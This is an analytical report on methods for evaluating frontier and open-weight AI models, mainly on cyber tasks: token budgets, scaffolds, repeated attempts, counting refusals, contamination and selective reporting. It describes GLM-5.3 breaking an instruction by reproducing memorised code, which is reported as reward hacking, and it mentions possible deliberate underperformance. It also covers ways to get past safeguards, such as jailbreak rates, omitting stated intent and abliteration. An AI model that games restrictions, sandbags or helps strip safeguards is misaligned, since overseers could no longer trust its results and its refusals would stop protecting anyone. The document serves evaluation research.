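### Counting what an agent spends

A model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold has to resend the conversation every turn. If each turn adds 4,000 tokens, the conversation is 400,000 tokens long after 100 turns, but the model has processed 4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) tokens, or about 20 million. Serving software can store intermediate results for text it has already processed, so re-reading that text takes much less computation, though still some.

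CAISI allows for this with a weighted count:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

If the model in this example also writes 200,000 tokens, the three terms come to 200,000, 92,000 and 400,000, for a total of 692,000 weighted tokens. This is within the 1 million limit that CAISI set for its hacking puzzles and for PortBench, a test of translating programs into other programming languages. Re-reading accounts for more than half of the total even at a weight of 2%, and it grows with the square of the number of turns. At the same rates, the agent would reach the limit at about turn 125, and a run of 200 turns would count as 2.2 million. CAISI doesn't explain its weights, but they resemble hosts' prices, with output the most expensive and repeated input the cheapest.

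AISI appears to count every token equally, so the same run would come to about 20.2 million. At these rates, an agent would reach AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt on narrow cyber tasks (short tests of single skills) after 34 turns, even though that limit is nominally higher than CAISI's 1 million.

A scaffold can reduce re-reading by summarising the conversation. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the scaffold replaces earlier turns with a summary written by the model whenever the conversation passes 130,000 tokens. Summarising also lets a run continue beyond the model's context window, but the summary may omit a detail that the agent needs later.

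Lee and Brumley limit each run to 300 turns instead of setting a token limit. A turn is one round of reasoning plus one tool call. They argue that a limit in dollars would penalise models with expensive providers and a limit in hours would penalise those with slow ones. Under the same turn limit, their runs without coaching cost an average of $0.77 for MiniMax M2.7 and $204 for Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model. But output per turn varied about threefold between models, so those that reason at length can do more thinking within the limit. And an evaluator who wants to know what someone could do with $50 needs a limit in dollars.

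Z.ai's results on ExploitGym, the exploitation test with two-hour and six-hour limits, show how much a comparison can depend on whether the budget is set in time or tokens. *GLM-5.3* explains that Z.ai adjusted the clock to each model's typical speed, which it took as 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's July 2026 model. At those speeds, GLM-5.3 can write at most about 830,000 tokens in two hours and Kimi K3 about 290,000. GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks within the two-hour limit and Kimi K3 solved 36. With six hours, or about 860,000 tokens, Kimi K3 solved 70. About half of GLM-5.3's lead therefore disappears when both models can write roughly the same amount.

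### How scores rise with the budget

An agent that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it was close to finishing. AISI tested frontier models at a wide range of token budgets in *More compute, more capability* (2026). About 8% of its narrow cyber tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. On two software engineering benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

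Low token limits cut off the longest tasks first. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, and millions on one that would take an hour. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens let them reach the same success rate on tasks that would take about 14 hours.

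AISI therefore wants evaluators to report a curve of scores against token budgets. An evaluator can draw one from a single set of long runs by noting how many tokens the agent had used at each success. This seems worth doing for any agent test, since it takes little more than running the test at the largest budget. METR (2026) takes a similar view, but considers a single score good enough when a larger budget barely changes it.

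The token budget is probably one reason CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified are lower than other evaluators', as CAISI notes. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 with a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens, half the limit for CAISI's hacking puzzles. CAISI doesn't report how many runs hit that limit, which would show whether a larger budget could have helped.

### Why GLM-5.2 has two scores on ExploitBench

CAISI's report of 8 July 2026 gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 ± 0.9 on ExploitBench. Fifteen days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the same model 24%. Z.ai's later table gives it 24.4.

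The last two figures probably come from the same measurement. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reproduces the institutes' chart, where GLM-5.2 has 24.4% and Kimi K3 has 32.2%. Z.ai's table has the same two numbers. Separate runs of a test this variable would rarely agree to one decimal place on both models, so Z.ai most likely copied the institutes' results. If so, its figure isn't an independent check on CAISI's set-up.

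UK AISI and CAISI don't explain the rise from 21.4 to 24. It is more than three times the stated error, so chance in the first measurement is unlikely to account for it. The scaffold is one possible explanation. For the July report, CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, switched the coaching on and allowed 300 messages per task, but the joint assessment doesn't give its settings.

The scoring rule also affects the results. Lee and Brumley run each task three times and pool the results, so a flag counts if any run earned it. The public leaderboard, which Epoch AI uses for its charts, averages the runs. When at least one run reached the middle tier on a flaw, about 60–80% of the runs did, so averaging would lower the results for that tier by 20–40%. The difference is smaller for the easy flags, which almost every run earns. CAISI's first score is 12% below the second, and a change from averaging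 to pooling could produce a gap of about that size. But neither publication specifies the scoring rule, so this is only a guess.

Comparisons between GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3, have the same problem. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in Claude Code and pooled three runs, but it doesn't say how the GLM-5.2 score listed beside that result was obtained. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Z.ai's table lists 88.2 for GLM-5.3 in Claude Code and 81.0 for GLM-5.2. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, the 81.0 came from a different scaffold, Terminus-2, and GLM-5.2 had scored 82.7 in Claude Code. With both models in Claude Code, GLM-5.3's lead would be 5.5 points instead of 7.2.

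### A simulated attack on a company network

"The Last Ones" is a much longer test, a 32-step attack on AISI's simulated company network, which has about 20 computers in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network and has a budget of 100 million tokens per run.

Over ten runs each, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Kimi K3 completed the attack once, so its other nine runs averaged about step 15. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable completed the attack in six and seven of their ten runs. The institutes turned off the US models' system-level safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same results from those models.

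AISI reports that GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. More tokens would probably not have helped much. AISI can't tell from the step counts whether the model lacked a specific hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The counts also don't measure how much better one model is than another, since some steps may be much harder than others.

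*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the other open-weight model. GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in Irregular's own suite. Irregular reports that Kimi K3 kept track of its progress and recovered from failed approaches.

Kimi K3's complete run is limited evidence for two reasons. First, the simulated network has a deliberate route through it, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alerts. The institutes conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directs it to and provides initial access. Second, the institutes presumably tested a hosted copy, since they published the assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and mention that the model's hosting arrangements limited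 which tests they could run. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed reported, but the downloaded files may not achieve the same result.

"The Last Ones" is also becoming too easy for the best closed models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no planted route. Both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every run they completed. "The Last Ones" can still distinguish between models like GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which fail it most of the time.

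The open-weight models were cheaper to run than Opus. AISI estimates that a full run costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed.

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs many more tokens to do the same work, so AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. The models with lower token prices were still cheaper, at least on tasks easy enough for both models to solve reliably. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

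### What repeated attempts add

Cheap runs let people try again. If a model has a probability p of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, it has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 90% chance in 22. Such a model may therefore be good enough for someone who can keep trying.

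Kimi K3's record of one success in ten suggests a p of 0.1, but with only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval goes from 0.25% to 44.5%. The chance of at least one success in five attempts would be about 1% at the lower end and about 95% at the upper end. The institutes don't report any complete runs by GLM-5.2, but this is only weak evidence that it is less likely to finish, because a model with a p of 0.1 would fail all ten runs 35% of the time. The average step is better evidence that Kimi K3 is stronger, because it uses all the runs, including the failures.

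Comparisons between Kimi K3 and the best models are more reliable. If Kimi K3 had the same chance of success as a model that finished seven runs out of ten, a gap this wide between their results would appear only about 2% of the time.

Reducing the uncertainty takes many more runs. To estimate a p of around 0.1 to within 5 percentage points, an evaluator would need about 140 runs, which would cost roughly $6,400 with GLM-5.2. AISI has released optstop, a tool that directs runs to the tasks where results are still uncertain and stops when the estimates are precise enough. This should save money on large test suites, but ten runs of one long task would still be too few for a useful estimate.

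The formula can mislead when an evaluator applies it to an average over many tasks. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts across a benchmark succeed. If every task has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, the model will solve about 41% of the tasks when given five attempts at each. If the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, it will still solve 10% with five attempts. The average is the same in both cases, so evaluators need to publish results for each task.

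Price also matters, because a cheaper model can make more attempts for the same money. One run of Opus 4.6 costs $85, which would pay for 71 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro. If DeepSeek V4-Pro had a 1% chance of finishing "The Last Ones" on each run, 71 runs would give it a 51% chance of at least one success. But it got less far than Anthropic's older Sonnet 4.5, so its true chance may be so close to zero that no affordable number of attempts would be enough.

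Splitting a fixed budget into more attempts can also be a mistake. No model AISI tested could finish "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a budget of 100 million tokens, one long run would work better than ten runs of 10 million, which would probably all fail. On short tasks, where a model sometimes starts badly and never recovers, several fresh attempts may work better.

Repeated attempts should count only if the user can recognise a success. An attacker usually knows when an attack has worked, so the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success. However, failed attempts on a real network could alert the defenders. Someone who asks for a legal summary and gets five different answers may not know which is right, so the average success rate is more useful.

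Some scaffolds allow repeated attempts within a single run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, agents could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the scaffold stopped a run if three submissions in a row were essentially the same. ExploitBench's unlimited grading also allows repeated attempts. A reported "single attempt" could therefore mean one answer or hundreds, so evaluators should report the number of submissions as well as the number of runs.

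### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each?

Evaluators can compare models in the same scaffold or give each one the scaffold that suits it best. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent exploitation tests that differ on this. ExploitBench's main results come from an identical scaffold for every model, while ExploitGym uses the one each developer recommends.

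The main argument for a common scaffold is that when the prompt, tools and limits are the same, differences in scores come from the weights or from how well they fit that scaffold. Lee and Brumley kept the coached results separate because some models follow such instructions and others ignore them, so combining the results would mix instruction-following with skill. A common open-source scaffold is also easier to keep fixed. Z.ai names the version of Claude Code it used, 2.1.207, but the version current at the time of a later evaluation may behave differently.

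The argument for individual scaffolds is that people use models that way. Developers may train a model with a particular set of tools, so a neutral scaffold can put it at a disadvantage. Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. It reached the middle tier on 20 flaws, compared with 13 in the common scaffold, and the average cost per run was $10 instead of $51. It also took full control on one flaw where it had fallen just short in the common scaffold.

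Lee and Brumley call this improvement small because Codex added only one success at the top of the ladder, where Mythos Preview had 18 in the common scaffold. That is fair for the largest differences between models, since Mythos Preview led on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym and its advantage doesn't depend on either choice of scaffold. (Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran its own models on both tests, though ExploitBench's creators checked the results and transcripts for their benchmark.) But a rise from 13 to 20 is large compared with the differences between the other models, and the reversal between GPT-5.5 and Gemini shows that changing the scaffold can alter their order.

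Testing each model with its own best scaffold is also unfair, because finding the best one depends on how much effort someone puts in. A company may have spent months adapting a scaffold to its own model, while an evaluator spends an afternoon on one for an open-weight rival. Open-weight models may not have an obvious scaffold of their own, and Z.ai used a competitor's for many of its GLM-5.3 tests.

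The common scaffold is the better default for comparing weights, as long as the evaluator checks that it doesn't handicap one of the models. Running a sample of tasks in each developer's recommended scaffold would be enough to catch a large effect. If the order of two models changes, the evaluator should publish both sets of scores and not rank them. For a single model's off-the-shelf score, the scaffold its developer names is still the better choice. The choice of scaffold changed GLM-5.2's Terminal-Bench score by only 1.7 points, but that result and the coaching results for GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 aren't enough to tell how much it would matter on a longer task such as "The Last Ones".

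## Telling refusal from inability

An agent can fail a task because it runs out of tokens, makes a mistake, or refuses to try. If the scoring code gives zero in all these cases, the score combines the model's ability with its tendency to refuse. For a closed model, that score may still describe what customers get. But people who download an open-weight model can cheaply remove its refusals and then use any capability the refusals had hidden. A low score caused by refusals is therefore weak evidence about an open-weight model's capability.

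The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* applies the same distinction to terrorist misuse. A model's capability limits the help it could give, while its guardrails and disposition determine what it shares. In a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, almost a third of responses gave meaningful help to someone preparing an attack, even with the guardrails in place.

### The arithmetic of refused tasks

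Suppose a model is given 100 tasks. It refuses 20, solves 40 and fails the other 40. Its score is 40% if refusals count as failures, and 50% (40 out of 80) if the evaluator leaves them out. To measure capability, the evaluator needs to know how many tasks the model would have solved if it had attempted them all. That depends on q, the share of the refused tasks that it would have solved:

score if willing = (solved + q × refused) / total = (40 + 20q) / 100

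The result is 40% if q is 0 and 60% if q is 1. Without more evidence, the result could be anywhere in that range, which is always as wide as the refusal rate.

The 50% figure assumes that q is 0.5, meaning that the model would do as well on the refused tasks as it did on the others. If the refused tasks are the hardest ones, q might be 0.1, which gives 42%. If they are easy tasks that happen to sound alarming, q might be 0.9, which gives 58%.

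Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, provide some extreme examples. They ran each model three times on the 39 hacking puzzles of a benchmark called Cybench, for 117 runs per model, and counted refusals as failures. The last two columns of this table follow from their counts:

| Model | Runs refused | Score with refusals as failures | Score on the other runs | Possible range |
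|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 86.4% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 86.9% | 79.5–88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 98.7% | 65.8–99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 100% | 9.4–100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | none left | 0–100% |

Leaving out the refused runs reverses the order of the three GPT-5.6 models. Sol, the largest, solved all 11 runs it didn't refuse. Those may have been easy puzzles, so 100% isn't a reliable estimate of its ability either. Fable 5 refused every run before using a single tool, and Kassianik and colleagues say its 0% is not evidence of zero capability. Both models did well on a second test, investigating attacks using security logs. Sol refused nothing there and got 97.8% of the answers right, while Fable 5 refused 5 of 93 runs and got 95.7% right.

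DeepSeek V4 Flash is the only open-weight model in the table. Its raw score on the hacking puzzles is nine times Sol's, but that doesn't necessarily mean it is nine times as good at solving them.

### Are the refused tasks harder?

An evaluator can get some idea of q by checking how other models did on the refused tasks. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) did this for Claude Fable 5, which answered only 108 of its 181 tasks in preparing and analysing biological data. It rated each task's difficulty by the share of points that eight other models lost on it. The refused tasks averaged 0.309 and the answered ones 0.262, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.47).

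The averages don't show it, but Fable 5's refusals seem to have depended much more on a task's subject than on its difficulty. Of the 32 families of related tasks, it refused every task in 12 and none in 16. It refused all ten tasks in a group on protein data, though they were easy for the other models (0.144), and answered all four in a genetics group that was hard for the others (0.667).

Huang and colleagues warn that the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean the refused tasks are a random sample. They report Fable 5's scores together with the share of tasks it answered, and leave it out of the ranking. This seems right because the model's average of 83.8 for analysis would have been the highest in the table, even though it answered only 57% of those tasks.

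The check is less useful for dangerous skills. A model may refuse the tasks that most resemble real attacks, and those tasks may also demand the most skill. It could also be unusually weak in the subjects it refuses, for example if the developer kept dangerous material out of its training data. Other models' scores would then make q look too high.

### Recognising a refusal

All of these calculations depend on counting refusals correctly. Kassianik and colleagues used software that counted a run as a refusal if a message made no tool call and included a phrase expressing apology, inability or policy, or if the provider's content filter sent a signal. The same rule could count a run as a refusal when the model had worked on a puzzle for an hour and then written that it was unable to find the answer. Some of the refusals in the table may therefore be real failures, which would help explain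 why Terra solved 77 of its other 78 runs. Fable 5's refusals are clearer because it never started.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biosecurity tasks, has a second model read the full record of a run and decide whether the agent declined. The test counts the agent's own refusals separately from blocks by the provider, and leaves both out of the pass rate. Evaluators who use a hosted copy of an open-weight model need to separate the two because a host's filter doesn't affect people who run the weights themselves.

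A model can refuse a task without saying so. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine tests of persuasion on fifteen models. In one test, a model had to write a paragraph supporting a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never declined openly, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead. The fifteen models declined in one of these two ways in 12% to 84% of their paragraphs, and those that declined most had the lowest scores. When the evaluators counted only the paragraphs that supported the claim, Sol succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63%.

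Open-weight models can be affected just as badly. In another of the tests, the model plays a con artist who tries to talk a second model into donating money. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused nearly every game. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored each refusal as zero. They say this describes the model as deployed, whereas excluding refusals describes the model when it complies. The near-zero result is accurate as an off-the-shelf score, but it doesn't show how well gpt-oss-120b would do after someone had removed its refusals.

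Five of the seven academic studies the tests came from don't mention refusals. A model might also accept a task and do badly on purpose, which counting refusals would not reveal.

### Which safeguards evaluators leave on

CAISI uses different set-ups to test capability and safeguards. For the capability tests in its GLM-5.2 assessment, it had the system-level safeguards of the three closed models (GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview) switched off so that filters would not hide the models' capabilities. Every model kept its trained refusals.

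In the safeguard tests, the closed models had the same filters as their public versions. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 ran without added filters, as they would for someone who hosts them privately.

CAISI's capability tests run both open and closed models without filters but with their trained refusals. The public can't switch off the filters on GPT-5.5, so its score is higher than an ordinary customer could get on tasks that the filters block. Users of GLM-5.2 can get at least its measured score, and more if refusals lowered it. The set-up is a reasonable way to compare the models' skill, but it overstates the advantage a criminal would gain by choosing a closed model.

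Models can differ widely in how often they refuse. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark.

DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI got past these refusals with a small number of repeat attempts, and describes its tests of recent open-weight models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". By contrast, Kassianik and colleagues ended a run at the first refusal, even if the model refused only occasionally.

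Repeating a refused attempt can help get past the refusal when refusals are partly random. If a model refuses a task half the time, the chance that it refuses all three further attempts is one in eight. If it refuses every time, repeating doesn't help. The evaluator should repeat only refused attempts, since repeating ordinary failures would give the model extra chances to succeed.

Refusals can go unnoticed when an evaluator publishes a single score. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave one figure per benchmark and didn't mention refusals. The model scored an estimated 32% on CAISI's hacking puzzles, based on a subset of them. AISI's experience suggests that a few of the failures could have been refusals, but the published figures don't show whether any were. There were probably few, because Kassianik and colleagues recorded no refusals from the same model in 114 runs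 on Cybench.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses

CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 show how much refusals depend on how a request is made. One test consists of 30 single requests for help with hacking, such as developing malicious code and evading common defences. Because many security tasks also have legitimate uses, CAISI gave each request a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests.

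It also refused most of them when CAISI used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past refusals. CAISI tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on each model and kept the most effective. On GLM-5.2, even the best one tended to reduce the relevant detail in the answers. A jailbroken answer is therefore a poor measure of what a model knows, because the jailbreak itself can make the answer less useful.

The results were very different when GLM-5.2 worked as an agent. CAISI gave it 10 tasks from ExploitBench and counted how many messages it completed before it refused or something blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused within the 300-turn limit. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a model that refused one such task in four would get through ten without a refusal only 6% of the time. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting exploit development or network attacks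 either.

These ExploitBench tasks don't state a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse more because of stated malicious intent than because of the work itself, so an attacker could avoid most refusals by leaving the intent out. This also makes its score on the full benchmark easier to interpret as a measure of capability, since refusals probably account for little of what it missed.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive questions than the US models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI graded the answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so the results measure willingness to answer, and a detailed answer could still be wrong.

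CAISI calls its safeguard results a "lower bound" because they measure how easily someone can misuse the model through prompting alone. People who have the weights can use any prompt CAISI tried, write better ones, or alter the weights so that the model stops refusing (one common family of methods is called abliteration). Misuse is therefore at least as easy as the tests indicate, and probably easier. The measured refusal rate is the most protection a user can expect from the weights, and it could fall to almost nothing in a modified copy.

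Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they report that the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards on. When CAISI tried public jailbreaks on GLM-5.2, they mostly failed to get malicious cyber requests through. GLM-5.3 may be easier to get past than its predecessor, or Anthropic may have used more effective techniques.

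An evaluator has to change the weights to find out whether a model can do the tasks it refuses. OpenAI did this in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, where it fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology and hacking. By the definitions used here, the result is a modified score and doesn't describe the model as released.

### One number or two?

An off-the-shelf report could give only the raw score, with refusals as failures, or add a second figure that discounts them.

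There is a good case for reporting only the raw score. Refusals are part of what the developer released, and an ordinary user who doesn't get help has been let down whatever the reason. The raw score also tests every model on the same tasks. Leaving out refusals changes the set of tasks for each model, which can reward a model for attempting only tasks that are easy for it. It also requires someone to decide what counts as a refusal, which Sol's corrected claims show can be difficult.

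A second figure is useful because a government judging how dangerous a release might be needs to know about skills that users could unlock. If evaluators report only the raw score, a developer could make a model look less capable by training it to refuse more, even though anyone could undo that training after release. Two models that both score 40% could also need very different responses if one failed the remaining tasks and the other refused them.

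In safety tests, refusals can raise a model's score instead of lowering it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures whether models refuse harmful requests. If the index counted only those refusals, a model that refused everything would get the highest score, so the company also tests whether models answer harmless requests of the same kinds. The same model would score zero on a capability test. Both scores would be misleading without a separate count of refusals.

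On balance, reports on open-weight models should give the raw score first, because it is what the released model achieved. They should then give the range of possible scores, which requires no assumption about the refused tasks, along with the number of refusals and the rule used to identify them. Readers can then work out the score on attempted tasks. Dementaviciute and colleagues also recommend reporting refusals, including indirect ones, separately from success.

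The extra work is small when refusals are rare. The standard error of GLM-5.2's score on CAISI's hacking puzzles is 2.9 points. If the model had refused 1% of the puzzles, the refusals could have changed its score by at most one point, and a sentence giving the count would be enough. If it had refused 20%, they could have changed its score by up to 20 points, far more than the sampling error, and the evaluator would need to repeat the refused puzzles or reword them neutrally before drawing conclusions about capability. When a model refuses nearly everything, as gpt-oss-120b did in the con-artist game, the evaluator should report that the test didn't measure its ability.

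## Choosing tests and turning scores into a capability level

In spring 2026, two published assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro's capabilities differed by about six months of progress. The benchmark results in DeepSeek's technical report put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI ran its own tests and found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score, so a major set-up error is unlikely. The two assessments differed mainly in their choice of tests.

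### Where the tests disagree

CAISI used nine benchmarks:

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
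| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek V4 is ahead of Opus 4.6 or within a point of it on the science and mathematics tests, but trails it by 14 to 17 points on the last three rows. It trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on GPQA-Diamond and 34 on PortBench. The GPQA-Diamond gap is only about twice its standard error, going by the errors in CAISI's July report, and the PortBench gap is nearly six times its standard error.

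DeepSeek V4 did badly on PortBench and CAISI's version of ARC-AGI-2, the only two tests whose questions are not public. One possible explanation is that it had seen some of the public questions in training. But it also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which come from a public platform. Unlike the other tests, these three require either long stretches of work with tools or solving unfamiliar kinds of puzzles, and DeepSeek V4 may be weaker at that.

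### Contamination and held-out tests

A benchmark is contaminated for a particular model if its questions or answers were in that model's training data. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. Developers train on huge collections of web pages, and people post benchmark questions, solutions and discussions online. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the questions and can solve a share a of the others by its own efforts. Then

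score = m + (1 − m) × a

If a is 60% and m is 20%, the score is 68%. The evaluator sees only the score and can't calculate a from it without knowing m.

A held-out benchmark avoids the problem because its questions are private. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it. The ARC Prize Foundation calls one set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks "semi-private" because a limited number of outside parties may have seen them.

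Test questions are easier to keep secret when the model has open weights. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on servers it controlled, so DeepSeek could not see the questions. It tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models in its July report through cloud services, which meant sending the questions outside its own servers each time. Contracts may well stop anyone from training on them, but if a private test does leak this way, it will tend to leak to closed developers, and open-weight models will look further behind than they are.

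GLM-5.2 shows a similar pattern to DeepSeek V4. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, at 42% against 60%. The gap was smaller on the public SWE-bench Verified, where GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%.

A cleaner check on contamination keeps the type of task fixed and changes only how familiar it is. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how Epoch AI did this with the video game Slay the Spire. The game came out nearly a decade ago and models have learned a lot about it, so Epoch AI also had them play the 2026 sequel. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel. The comparison is imperfect because the sequel's hardest setting is easier, but it still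 shows that the models' wins didn't come from prior knowledge alone.

### GLM-5.3 and remembered code

Irregular found a more direct sign of prior exposure when it tested the GLM-5.3 weights as Z.ai released them. In one set of tests, it planted flaws in copies of open-source programs and asked the model to find them. A model that remembers the original program can find the flaw by noticing what has changed. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, sometimes by giving the model an early clue and sometimes only by supporting a finding it had already reached.

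How much of the score remains after discounting memory depends on whether the model needed it to find the flaws. Suppose a model finds 50 of 100 planted flaws and memory plays some part in 40 of them. If memory was essential every time, the model would have found only 10 in unfamiliar code. If memory only confirmed flaws the model had already identified, it would still have found 50. Running the same test on private code would show which is true. Cutting off internet access would not help, because the memorized code is in the model's weights.

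Planted flaws exaggerate the value of remembering open-source code. A model can find a planted flaw by comparing the program with the version it remembers, but a long-standing flaw in a real program is in both versions. Memory is still a real ability, and attackers do target open-source software. However, remembering the code should help mainly with flaws introduced after the model's training data ends.

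Using remembered code broke no rule in those tests. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly reproduced remembered code word for word and reached correct answers that way. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means getting the result a test rewards by evading a restriction the test depends on.

A grader that checks only the answers counts a run as a success even if the model relied on recall after being told not to. The score then includes recall that the test was supposed to exclude, and it doesn't show that the model ignores restrictions. As with refusals, the remedy is for the evaluator to read the transcripts and report rule-breaking successes separately. These successes are poor evidence that the model can find flaws in unfamiliar code, but they should still be reported because a user who doesn't forbid recall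 would benefit from it.

Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so memorisation doesn't necessarily favour GLM-5.3 in comparisons. It also has no obvious bearing on Irregular's other main result, which came from simulated attacks with many dependent steps. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 such scenarios at least once and refused none, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests.

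### Selective reporting

A developer can mislead people with accurate scores by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose a new model scores 5 points lower than its rival on average, but the difference varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 10 points. The new model will still win on about 31% of tests. A developer who runs 40 tests and publishes only the 12 or so wins can make the weaker model look like the stronger one.

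Few developers are that blatant, but they do choose which tests to publish, and they may have steered training towards the same ones. Moonshot AI published results on 35 benchmarks when it announced Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted 30 on which Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 and 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the model probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use, and points out that Moonshot ran every test at maximum effort, typically using many more tokens than rival models.

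An evaluator can guard against selective testing by fixing the list of tests before seeing any results. CAISI says it committed to its overall suite in advance, which is the best reason to trust its result over DeepSeek's. The chart contrasting the two is less persuasive, because CAISI built half of it from tests that DeepSeek had left out. A fairer comparison uses the whole suite, including the mathematics tests on which DeepSeek V4 did well.

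The commitment would be more credible if CAISI published the list beforehand, which it could do without revealing any private questions. Its suite also changes over time. The July results for GLM-5.2 have no abstract-reasoning test, and they include ExploitBench, which was not in the May table. Both changes may have good reasons, but readers can't tell whether CAISI decided on them before the results came in.

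### From scores to a level

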